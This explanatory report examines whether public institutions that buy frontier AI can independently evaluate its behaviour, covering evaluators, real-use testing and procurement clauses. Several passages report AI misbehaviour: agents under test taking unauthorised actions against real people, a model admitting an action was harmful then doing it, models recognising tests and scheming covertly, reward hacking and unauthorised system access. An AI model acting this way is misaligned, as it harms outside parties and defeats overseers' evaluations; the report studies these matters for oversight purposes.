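# Large public institutions as independent evaluators of frontier AI behaviour

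## Background: who tests frontier AI models and who buys them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. In autumn 2026 these include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini models. The companies that train them are called developers, or labs. Most of what the public knows about how frontier models behave comes from the developers themselves, or from small groups of specialists who test with the developers' consent. Health services, armed forces, and tax and benefits agencies now use these models in their daily work, so they might learn things that neither the developers nor the specialists can, or things that people would not believe if a developer said them.

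### Capability and behaviour

Frontier models are hard to test largely because they are general-purpose. A developer trains a model on a very large body of text and other data, then trains it further to follow instructions and to refuse certain requests. The same model can draft a contract, write software or summarise a patient's record, so a tester has to guess at its uses and then pick a sample of them to test.

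An evaluation is a planned test or study of what an AI system does, with a stated method and measure. The evaluator typically writes a set of tasks or scenarios and runs the model on each one, often several times because the same request can produce different answers. The evaluator then scores the outputs against a rule fixed beforehand. The scores can support claims about capability, meaning what a model can do when someone sets it up to do its best, and about behaviour, meaning what it actually does, how often, and under what conditions. The research programme of the UK's AI Security Institute covers both. Under "cyber misuse", its researchers ask how much AI systems can help with an attack, and under "alignment", they ask how reliably the systems behave as intended.

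Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (a system card is the technical report a developer publishes with a new model) that this model and its sibling Mythos 5.1 had the strongest cyber capabilities of any it had released. In the same document, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning from a model acting against its makers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to uncertainty left by recent disclosures of incidents involving models' behaviour during cybersecurity evaluations.

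For a public office, a model's behaviour is usually a more pressing concern than its capability. A benefits agency can assume that a frontier model can explain the rules on housing costs. It needs to know how often the model states a rule wrongly when a claimant writes in broken English and leaves out half the facts, and whether the error costs the claimant money. The answer would be safety evidence, meaning information that should change someone's estimate of how often, how badly or under what conditions an AI system causes harm.

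### How a model reaches a public office

In this report, a public buyer is a large public institution that buys AI systems and uses them in its own work. The supplier is the company that sells to it, which is sometimes also the developer. On 31 August 2026, the US Defense Department launched ChatGPT Mil, a version of OpenAI's chatbot for work involving controlled unclassified information, as Oliverio reported in *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026).

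Cloud companies also resell access to models. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra lists Microsoft Azure and Amazon's AWS Bedrock as channels for the model, alongside OpenAI's own API. A public body that already rents computing from Microsoft or Amazon may therefore get the model through its existing supplier.

In other cases, the model comes inside another company's product. Grimm's *Getting frontier access* describes frontier models running inside Maven, a military targeting and data system from the US software company Palantir. An AI scribe, software that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note, can likewise be sold by one company and run on another's model. A few institutions run models themselves. Grimm reports, based on private conversations, that European Commission staff who handle private material have to use outdated Llama models, which the Commission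 hosts on its own services.

What a test can show depends on how the tester reaches the model. Developers mostly test the model itself, while officials use a product to which a supplier may have added standing instructions, document search and filters. In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic acknowledged weaknesses in some areas of child safety and wrote that it had largely dealt with them by updating the system prompt of claude.ai, the standing instructions its own chat service gives the model. A customer who reaches the model through a cloud platform writes its own system prompt and does not get that fix. Anthropic also sells one model in two forms. The online commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* explains that Fable is Mythos with added classifiers, which are programs that screen what passes through. Findings about one form may not hold for the other.

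Use in public institutions is large, though the published counts are rough. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary at the US Defense Department, said in September 2026 that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, its portal to several commercial models, and that about half a million used generative AI nearly every day. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, also quotes him as saying that there were roughly 80,000 users at the start of the second Trump administration. In the same week, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a higher figure from another senior official. The Next Web's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, published about three months earlier, gives 1.5 million *daily* users, which is hard to reconcile with half a million near-daily users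 in September. The safest reading is that well over a million people have used the portal and some hundreds of thousands depend on it. These counts don't measure the quality of the output, and when The Next Web published its article, the department had disclosed no error rates or accuracy measures for the platform.

### Who tests the models now

Developers do most of the testing and pay for it themselves. They test to decide whether a model is fit for release and which safeguards it needs, and they publish some of the results in system cards that can run past 200 pages. No outsider has comparable access to the model or the people who built it. But the same company chooses the tests, runs them, reports the results and sells the model. Outsiders can review the published system cards. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian institute Simula, compares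 that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assesses how transparent and verifiable the reporting is, but does not test the models.

The UK AI Security Institute is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced its creation at a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It aims to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and its staff test leading models before and after release. It has more than 100 technical staff and, by its own account, receives £66 million a year from the taxpayer. The government added £120 million in October 2026 (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The institute gets access to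 unreleased models only if developers agree. Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit Mythos 5.1 for testing before its release in September 2026. One refusal may not amount to a policy. The institute had tested GPT-6 Astra only days before, and Anthropic had given it an earlier Mythos model in April, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

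The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By November 2026 it had taken the name that heads its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general, and much of the centre's work still carries the older abbreviation, CAISI. Its task is to serve as industry's main point of contact in government for testing and to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Developers take part by voluntary agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in 2024, and three more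 developers followed in 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The centre receives $10 million a year of federal money, about an eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The article also says the centre has stopped publishing its research, which slightly overstates the case, since NIST's own list of the centre's output includes an entry on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August 2026, and draft guidance on evaluation that is open for comment until February 2027. The gap seems to be in public reports on American models.

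Private evaluators do some of the remaining testing. METR, a non-profit research group, tested Claude Fable 5.1 before the model's system card came out, and Anthropic reported that the findings agreed with its own view that the model poses a low risk of speeding up AI research on its own. Gray Swan, a security company, maintains a benchmark for prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that a model will read. Grants, government contracts and fees from developers can all fund this work, so a reader has to check who paid for each evaluation. Suppliers also test models for their own purposes. Harvey, which sells legal software, tried GPT-6 Astra early and praised its handling of complex legal tasks, and OpenAI quoted the praise in its launch announcement.

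Almost none of this work takes place where public servants use the models. The British government stressed that "these are controlled tests, not real-world use" when it published the institute's first survey of its results (*Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*). The survey drew on two years of testing in areas such as cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and human influence (*Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*, 2025). These priorities are sensible for a body worried about catastrophe, but they leave out everyday errors such as a wrongly summarised case file. Raconteur, writing for company buyers, notes that the institute does not assess how a model will affect a particular organisation, and that the buyer remains responsible for finding out. CAISI has begun to move towards serving buyers through an agreement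 with the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, but its stated remit still centres on national security.

### Buying, regulating, evaluating

Public bodies can buy, regulate or evaluate AI, and it is easy to confuse the powers that come with each role. A buyer can refuse a product or attach conditions to a contract, but those conditions bind only the supplier who signs. A regulator sets rules for a whole market and can punish those who break them. An evaluator produces findings but cannot make anyone act on them.

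ABC News uses the example of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, whose researchers crash cars with dummies inside, publish the data and prescribe national standards. The agency combines the roles of evaluator and regulator, and its authority over carmakers does not depend on buying their vehicles.

Neither Britain nor the United States has an equivalent for frontier AI. The British institute evaluates models but has to ask for access to them. In the United States, the rules are largely voluntary. The White House finalised a framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In September, President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing". Because regulation is so limited, large public buyers attract attention as a possible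 source of independent evidence. They already have the models, the users and a contract that the supplier wants to keep.

However, a buyer's role can conflict with that of an evaluator. Officials who have told ministers that a tool saves thousands of hours have a reason to avoid studies that might find otherwise. They may also depend on the supplier for the data they would need to evaluate the tool. Judging whether a public buyer is independent therefore requires considering the influence of both the developer and the buyer's own leadership.

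The empirical question about public buyers is whether they can produce evidence that is new, credible and consequential.

Evidence is new if the developer did not have it and could not easily have got it, or had it but kept it private. An agency that reruns a published benchmark and gets the same score adds some confidence, as METR's agreement with Anthropic did, but reveals nothing more about the model's behaviour. The Pentagon's user counts are new in a trivial sense, but they are not safety evidence because they should not change anyone's estimate of harm.

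Evidence is credible if someone who trusts neither the developer nor the agency has reason to accept it. Such reasons include a stated method, a sample large enough to support the claim, publication of unfavourable as well as favourable results, and an evaluator with little to gain from the outcome. Harvey may well have tested GPT-6 Astra carefully, but its endorsement does not meet this standard, because OpenAI chose the quotation and it came with no method or figures.

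Evidence is consequential if it leads someone with power over a model or its use to act differently. For example, a developer might retrain the model or add a safeguard, another buyer might rewrite its contract, or an agency might withdraw the tool. As a modest example, disclosures about model behaviour led Anthropic to raise its published risk estimate from "very low" to "low", although it still released the model.

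Passing one of these tests does not guarantee passing the others. A careful internal study can be new and credible but change nothing because nobody outside the agency reads it. An alarming anecdote can halt a programme before anyone has checked whether it is true.

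## What a public user can learn that a developer cannot

Suppose a benefits agency uses a frontier model to summarise claims before an official decides them. Months later, a tribunal overturns some of the decisions on appeal. The agency can go back to the case files and check whether the summary left out a fact that mattered. The developer can't, because it sees at most the model's input and output.

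Public buyers can provide evidence about a model because they can often calculate its error rate on real work. This requires comparing the model's outputs with ground truth, meaning a trusted record of the right answer or the real outcome. In much public work, the ground truth arrives late and ends up in the institution's own records, as a confirmed diagnosis, a court ruling or a tax assessment. The institution also has the case file that the model worked from, but it must have kept the model's output as well.

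Each of these steps can fail. Many offices keep only the signed version of a document and throw away the model's draft. The output being tested can also affect the outcome used to check it. If a summary omits a symptom and the doctor therefore orders no scan, there may never be a diagnosis to expose the mistake. Institutions also mostly learn the truth about cases that someone chose to investigate, which is why random tax audits are so useful.

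A public institution's staff do the same tasks as the model, or did until recently, so the institution can find out whether the model makes more mistakes than a caseworker does. It can also run several developers' models on the same cases. It earns no revenue from a good result, although its leaders may have other reasons to hope for one.

Developers have advantages that no ordinary customer can match, as the comparison below shows.

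| | Public buyer | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks and data | Its own real cases and full case files | Conversations that pass through its products, where users and contracts allow it to look |
| Outcomes | Often in its own records, months later | Rarely known once the conversation ends |
| Human performance | Its own staff on the same work | People it recruits for a study |
| Other companies' models | Side by side on the same cases | Available as to any other customer |
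| Inside the model | Outputs, sometimes with a summary of the reasoning | Weights (the numbers that make up the model), training history and full reasoning traces |
| Versions | Whatever the supplier currently provides | Unreleased and past versions, with a record of changes |
| Breadth of use | One institution | Many customers and countries |
| Revenue from a good result | None | Sales depend on it |

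A buyer also sees the setting in which the model is used. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and Health Technology Assessment* (Hill, Pulsford and colleagues, 2026) advises NICE, the body that assesses treatments and technologies for the National Health Service (NHS), on how to evaluate products that use frontier AI. Its main example is an assistant inside an electronic patient record. The assistant's effects depend on which data it can reach, whether clinicians must approve what it writes, and whether it can set off further actions. The paper recommends assessing the staff and the software together, and only the institution that employs the staff can observe that combination in daily work. Because the effects depend on the setting, a finding from one hospital may not hold in another. A remote update can also make the finding obsolete without changing the product's name.

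### Controlled tests and real use in the AI Airlock

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs the AI Airlock, a scheme in which it works with makers of AI medical devices to see how well existing rules suit their products. Phase 2 covered seven products between April 2025 and March 2026. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) concludes that controlled testing alone does not adequately reproduce real-world performance.

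The most direct evidence came from TORTUS, an AI scribe. Its maker tested two safety mechanisms in a virtual environment and then in a "shadow run" under real-world conditions. The Shell, which removes fabricated content, worked in both settings. The Context Guardrail, which protects against prompt injection, significantly reduced "scope drift" in virtual testing. Scope drift occurs when the scribe goes beyond documentation into something closer to clinical advice. The Guardrail had no significant effect in real use because clinicians were not trying to manipulate the system.

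A second TORTUS result is harder to interpret. About 39% of real-world notes showed signs of out-of-scope content without active guardrails, compared with 20% with them. MHRA does not explain how this drop fits with its statement that the Context Guardrail made no significant difference. Other guardrails may have caused the drop. Even 20% is high for a product whose legal status depends on its intended purpose.

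The developers also produced these case studies themselves. The studies are good evidence that real use can expose what a controlled test misses, but weaker evidence that a hospital would have found the same things on its own.

TORTUS reached a precision of 0.989 in real use, meaning that roughly 99% of what it produced was correct. Some of the regulator's expert advisers wanted fewer than one error in 100 from automated transcription, though clinicians acknowledged that nobody could guarantee their own accuracy above 99%. Workshop participants added that staff may check a reliable tool less carefully as they get used to it. An institution could look for this by tracking how long staff spend reviewing drafts and how much they edit them, whereas a developer testing a model before release has no such staff to observe.

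The human record is not always right either. Octopath, a product that examines tissue slides for cancer, found 32% more dividing cells than pathologists did, and molecular staining supported a high proportion of its detections. An institution that scored the software against its pathologists would have counted some correct detections as errors.

### A model's best and its consistent performance

Public offices handle the same kinds of case repeatedly, so they also find out whether a model that can do a task does it every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference between being able to do a task and doing it every time. The team at Google wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, in 136 families of four close variants.

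Each model answered every question six times. If it got *c* of the six right, its single-try score was *c*/6. The researchers then calculated the chance that four answers drawn from the six would all be right, which is C(*c*,4)/C(6,4), where C(*n*,4) is the number of ways to choose four items from *n*. A model with five right answers out of six scores 83% on a single try, but its chance of getting all four right is 5/15, or 33%. Multiplying the results for the four variants in a family gives the chance that all 16 answers are right.

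The five best models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try but averaged 86% when all 16 answers had to be right. Some other models dropped much further, such as Claude Opus 5.5, which fell from 91% to 63%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra fell only from 98% to 92%. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time and half from questions that it got right on some attempts. Testing each question once can easily miss these intermittent errors, which an office will run into when it puts thousands of similar letters through a model.

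These rates do not apply to office work. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model from an earlier panel had failed it, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. The study came from a developer, so measuring consistency does not require a public buyer. A buyer can add a measurement on its own cases, where it knows the consequences of an error.

On the original question in each family, a single human answer was right 91% of the time, so an occasional error does not make a model worse than a person. But the categories that were hardest for people tended to be the easiest for models. Officials who double-check only the cases that look difficult to them may therefore be checking the wrong ones.

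### Which behaviours ordinary use would reveal

A public buyer's advantage is greatest for errors that are frequent and can be checked. It shrinks as a behaviour becomes rarer or better hidden, and it is smallest for catastrophes, because the buyer gets the evidence only after the harm has happened.

Fabrication is the easiest behaviour to catch in ordinary use. If a clinical note records a drug that nobody mentioned, the doctor can notice the error and a recording of the consultation can confirm it. A letter that cites a non-existent regulation is just as easy to check. Such errors are common enough for an institution to count, provided staff still read closely.

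Omissions are harder to see, because an official who reads only the summary of a case file won't know what is missing. The institution can look for them by comparing a sample of summaries with the full files, or by working backwards from appeals and missed diagnoses. Ordinary use alone would reveal only some omissions, but the institution is still far better placed to find them than the developer, which often has neither the full file nor the outcome.

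Models sometimes agree with whatever view a user has expressed, which researchers call sycophancy, and users are poorly placed to notice it. An official who types that a claim looks fraudulent, and gets agreement, has little reason to complain. To find the problem, someone has to submit the same case with different opinions attached and see whether the assessment changes. A developer can run that test as easily as an agency can, but the agency knows which opinion turned out to be correct.

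Individual users see too few cases to notice most differences in quality between groups, such as worse summaries for people who speak through an interpreter. If an institution records the age, language or ethnicity of everyone it serves, it can compare error rates between groups. MHRA found that acceptable overall performance can hide gaps for particular groups, and that these may appear only after a product reaches a broader population. One Airlock participant, the maker of a skin cancer tool, explored how to monitor performance on skin tones that are scarce in British data. Large public institutions have a strong advantage in detecting such gaps, but only where their records include the relevant characteristic and enough people who share it.

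An agent, meaning a model that uses software tools to carry out a series of steps, can also take actions that nobody authorised. Ordinary use may reveal these actions if they leave traces in systems that the institution monitors. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes how its security staff noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems in July 2026. The institute investigated and found that AI agents under test had acted against real people and organisations outside the test. A health service with good network monitoring might catch a similar event, but would find it much harder to explain, because that requires the agent's full reasoning and the ability to rerun the situation with details changed.

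Ordinary use is a poor way to detect deliberate deception, in which a model misleads people in pursuit of some other aim, because a successful deception looks like normal work and a failed one may look like a mistake. Even specialists who search for it have trouble. The AI Security Institute found no sabotage of research by three Anthropic models, but warned that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success. A developer can inspect reasoning traces and vary the situation thousands of times, while a buyer usually sees each case once.

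Dangerous capabilities hardly show up in everyday use, because tax officials, for example, don't ask a model to break into a computer network. Specialists measure these capabilities by building practice networks and giving the model a lot of computing power. When the AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview this way, it allowed up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) per attempt, and performance was still improving at that limit. An armed force could build comparable tests, but that would be specialist evaluation, and its everyday use of chatbots would contribute almost nothing to it.

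### Models that recognise tests

Evidence from real use becomes more valuable if models can detect when they are being tested. A model that behaves better under test will look safer than it is. A model may also behave worse under test if it infers that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. In either case, the test no longer measures how the model will behave in an office.

Frontier models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of model activity, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to classify them. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each commercial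 developer outscored that developer's older ones. The study measured whether models can recognise tests when asked, not whether they raise the question themselves or act on the answer.

The evidence on how models act when they suspect a test is mixed. *SayDo* (2026) tested models on robot control in simulated environments. When the reasoning of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese model, showed suspicion of a test, 24% of its episodes were unsafe, against 39% of the others. The two other models with downloadable weights showed a difference in the same direction. Yet the researchers saw no systematic effect on outcomes, and in one episode the model suspected a test, considered refusing, and carried out the unsafe instruction anyway. The evidence is firmer in tests for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of a model's own aims. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) reports that covert actions can become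 less common when a model reasons that it is under evaluation, and more common when researchers remove that reasoning. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), at least one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model too often mentioned being tested.

The AI Security Institute had the same difficulty when it studied its July incident. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, first published October 2026) reports how eight models behaved in simulated situations like the original one. Anthropic's newer models took fewer unauthorised actions than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to identify the exercise as a test of alignment, so the researchers could not tell whether the models had become better behaved or better at spotting tests. When asked directly, Mythos 5 often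 said that an action would harm real people, then took that action when it resumed the task. A public body that interviews a model about how it would behave should therefore give the answers little weight.

Ordinary casework avoids much of this problem because a real claim has no artificial features for a model to detect. But some models describe themselves as being in a simulation even during real use, as Järviniemi and colleagues point out, and a model that mistakes a real claimant for an invented one may take less care. Any invented cases that an agency adds to its workload are also tests, which a model might detect. Test design is improving, too. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a test setting that models could not reliably distinguish from real use. If others can build such settings for casework, real use will lose some of its special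 value for evaluation, but the outcomes in an agency's files will remain just as valuable.

### What developers can learn from their own logs

Developers can also study real use, and on a scale that no single institution can match. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did so at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They took real conversations with existing models, removed personal identifiers, cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. AI graders then looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, including deceiving the user about tool use. After release, the team ran the same graders on real traffic to check its forecasts.

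The forecasts were often useful. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between models, the method predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For the types of prohibited content that OpenAI also tests with deliberately difficult prompts, the method was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for predictions based on those prompts. Most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. Models also suspected a test about as rarely in the simulated conversations as in real traffic. These results weaken the claim that only users can see how a model behaves outside a test.

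The method still makes large errors. One form of "reward hacking", in which a model games the measure used to train it, was 21 times as common as predicted, at 35.2 cases per 100,000 instead of 1.7. Across all 20 categories, the forecasts did no better on the team's main statistical measure than assuming that nothing would change.

The choice of data matters more for public institutions. Williams and colleagues used conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded ChatGPT Enterprise (the version for organisations), traffic through the API (which other software uses to reach a model), and every conversation with an attached file. Much official work consists of reading files, often through products that suppliers have built on an API, so the study provides little evidence about that work.

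The AI grader assessed only the model's final reply in each conversation. It could detect prohibited content and might catch a false statement about a tool, but it had no information about later events, such as a tribunal rejecting a decision or a patient's scan showing something else. A fluent summary that omits the decisive fact can pass such a check. Collecting more logs would not solve this problem, because the logs do not contain the missing information.

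Having many records to search helps a great deal in finding events that leave a recognisable trace. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. An initial scan of about 141,000 records found three. The company discovered a fourth only when it was preparing material for METR, the outside evaluator, and then widened the search to about 481 million records. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and no further case of similar severity emerged. The records came largely from testing and training, so they don't show how often such incidents happen to customers. But no hospital or tax office could search for a rare event on anything like that scale. The missed fourth case also shows that even a developer with all the records can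 search the wrong ones.

Public bodies could also borrow OpenAI's method. Williams and colleagues found that it still gave informative, if weaker, predictions when they used public collections of chats instead of private logs. A benefits agency could have a new model redo the work an earlier model did on closed cases, then compare the results with decisions that have since been upheld or overturned on appeal. This would test the new model on real tasks with known outcomes before the agency used it on any new claimants. The agency would need the right to keep its inputs and outputs, and access to the new version before the supplier switches the old one off.

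## Contract terms that require suppliers to provide evidence

Unless the contract requires it, a supplier may have no duty to let a benefits agency keep a model's outputs or try the next version before switching to it.

An agency can ask for evidence at each stage of a large public purchase. It first writes down its requirement, which gives suppliers something to prove if it is measurable, such as "summaries that omit a decisive fact in fewer than one case in 200", rather than just "an assistant that summarises claims". The agency then publishes a solicitation, the document that invites bids, which can ask for test results or a trial on sample cases. Officials score the bids, and the weight they give to accuracy affects how hard suppliers will work to demonstrate it, an issue discussed later in relation to Ontario's purchase of AI scribes. The winning bidder signs clauses that fix what evidence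 it owes after the sale. If the agency hasn't considered evidence before signing, it has to rely on the supplier's goodwill to get it. On delivery, the agency can withhold acceptance until the installed system passes the same tests as the demonstration version. By renewal, the agency is in a strong bargaining position because it has months of results and the supplier wants to keep the business.

### What suppliers disclose when asked

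The easiest way to ask suppliers for evidence is with a questionnaire. The GovAI Coalition, formed by US state and local governments in 2023, publishes an AI FactSheet with 23 open-ended questions for suppliers about a system's purpose, training data, performance and governance. More than 300 public organisations have used it. For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), a study led from Carnegie Mellon University, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues analysed 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public bodies.

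Two researchers scored the answers from 1, for little or no relevant information, to 3, for substantive disclosure. Suppliers did best at explaining what their product was for, with 16 of the 39 forms getting the top score. For training data, 22 forms got the lowest score. Answers about performance were just as poor, with 21 forms giving no results. Of those 21, 18 mentioned a measure but gave no number. Some suppliers did give a figure, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", but didn't describe the test data. None reported a test on a public dataset, which would have made it easier to compare products. One answered the performance question with a 70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time, which doesn't show whether the reports were accurate.

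Several suppliers said little because they worried that competitors could get their written answers through public-records law. Many had built their product on another company's model and couldn't describe training data they had never seen. Some treated the coalition's public registry of completed forms as advertising, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its form. The coalition's review mainly checks that a form is complete, so the answers amount to self-attestation, which means that buyers accept a supplier's statements without outside checking.

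Kuehnert and colleagues still find the form useful because it gives officials something to ask about. One supplier wrote that it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process", so an official can ask who the reviewers are, how many outputs they read and what they have found. A public employee recalled a supplier that gave an imperfect answer because it trusted the agency not to use the form against it. The researchers advise the coalition against certifying products on the forms alone, and suggest that agencies combine them with audits, pilots or tests.

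The study is weaker evidence about frontier developers because eight of the nine supplier representatives interviewed worked for firms with 50 employees or fewer, and disclosure was voluntary. A large company bound by a contract may disclose more, or its lawyers may be better at limiting what it has to disclose.

### The right to test

The General Services Administration (GSA), the US federal purchasing agency, now has a binding contract clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, for purchases of chatbots, agents and other products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) traces the clause through drafts in January, March and June 2026. The final version took effect on 19 October. GSA issued it as a class deviation, a departure from its own regulations that it can apply before formal rulemaking. Contracting officers can also add the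 clause to existing contracts, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026).

Under the clause, the government may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factor it chooses, and may suspend use of the model at any time. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) points out that this right covers the system as configured for its users, so an agency can test the product its officials use, with the supplier's instructions and filters in place. The contractor must make "best efforts" to provide the necessary tools and interfaces. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the clause also overrides conflicting terms of service, so a supplier should not be able to use its standard terms to block a test.

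The most common problem is that the agency has no tests to run. It needs its own cases with known answers, a scoring method and staff who can interpret the results. Automated tests also suit some work better than others. For example, they can check a benefit rate more easily than they can spot an omission.

The clause also requires a contractor, before discontinuing a model, to use reasonable efforts to give the agency access to the old and new versions at the same time, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. The June draft had the same periods, and the law firm PilieroMazza described them as far less burdensome for contractors than GSA's earlier proposal. A month is long enough for an agency to rerun closed cases whose outcomes it already knows, but too short to see how tribunals treat new decisions.

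If another company controls the model, the contractor can promise less. It must forward that company's retirement notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor once it is available. Zava gives an example of how little time this can leave a buyer. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic gave 61 days' notice that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI had scheduled its Evals dashboard and API, which customers use to run tests, to shut down on the same day as that model. A buyer that used OpenAI's tools to compare suppliers would have had to rebuild its tests during the notice period, when it also needed to run them.

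### Logs, notices and incident reports

When something goes wrong, an agency needs a record of what the system did. For agents, the GSA clause requires the contractor to provide, through a documented API, a summary of recorded intermediate actions, the sources retrieved, the choice of model for each request and access by human reviewers. Such a record could show that an agent opened the wrong claimant's file before it drafted a letter, but it would not reliably show why. The clause states that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning".

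The duty also covers only what the system already does and records. If a required logging function doesn't exist when the agency awards the contract, the contractor may develop it later and offer an interim substitute. The agency's records could then be least complete in the first months of use, when its staff are still learning the product.

Records can also be lost when a contract ends, because the clause requires the contractor to permanently delete government data, including copies and backups, unless the agency directs otherwise in writing. This is sensible for privacy, but an agency that expects appeals to continue for another year has to export the model's outputs first.

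During the contract, the supplier must report within seven calendar days any material change that makes the model less accurate or truthful, increases bias or weakens its safeguards. The notice must explain the change and its purpose, how the supplier evaluated it, and what negative effects the supplier found. This could give an agency information that it would struggle to get from public system cards, because the notice covers the product the agency uses.

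However, the seven days start when the supplier identifies the change. A supplier that rarely tests its product will identify few problems and owe few notices. The clause therefore works best if the agency also runs a fixed set of cases at regular intervals, so it can notice a decline the supplier missed.

The clause also requires a contractor to report a material violation of its terms within 72 hours. A leak of claimants' records would probably qualify, but a summary that omits a claimant's disability might not, even if she loses money as a result, because such an error need not breach any term. To collect safety evidence, a contract would have to define incidents by harm, include near misses, and assign someone to investigate them. It should also require the agency to tell the supplier about errors, since claimants usually contact the agency rather than the supplier.

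### Audits, publication and subcontractors

An audit right lets a buyer, or an inspector it appoints, examine the supplier's records, which might include failed tests, complaints from other customers, or a decision to release an update despite a known problem. Suppliers resist such access to protect trade secrets. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that GSA's June draft exempted trade secrets from its documentation duties. Under the final clause, contractors can show compliance partly through subcontractors' attestations and records of their own due diligence. The agency may therefore end up with self-attestation again, from subcontractors it has no contract with.

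Jessica Tillipman, associate dean for government procurement law studies at George Washington University, notes in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (2026) that contractors can face liability under the False Claims Act if a failure in the AI supply chain makes their material certifications false. This threat should discourage a supplier from inventing test results. It does less to discourage vague claims, because "high accuracy" with no number attached is hard to prove false.

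A right to test is also different from a right to publish. If an agency finds that a model omits facts from one summary in 50 but has to keep the result confidential, other buyers can't use the result and outsiders can't check it. A contract can settle this in advance by letting the agency publish its results and method and name the exact version it tested. The suppliers' worries about public records suggest they would write less down if they expected their answers to be published. An agency can avoid part of this problem by publishing its own measurements, which needn't contain any of the supplier's secrets.

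Agencies often contract with firms that build their products on someone else's model. A "flow-down" is a duty that the contractor must pass on to its own suppliers. GSA's final clause limits flow-downs to subcontractors that handle government data, and requires the main contractor to make only its best efforts to vet them. During the consultation, Nvidia's Bruce Andrews wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", as Will reports.

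This is a good rule for protecting privacy, but it can miss the company that knows most about the model. A developer that runs the model on its own servers handles the agency's data and should fall under the clause. If the contractor runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the developer may never handle the data and may owe the agency nothing. Even a cooperative contractor may then have little to disclose about how the developer trained or tested the model.

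### Terms that serve other policies

Some contract terms affect which model an agency buys without producing any safety evidence. A term produces evidence only if someone measures what the system does, or records what it did, and passes the result on. Much of the GSA clause is meant to protect data. The June draft barred contractors from using government data to train models, according to a summary by PubKGroup, a procurement news service. This protects citizens but also limits what developers can learn from official work, which makes the agency's own studies more valuable.

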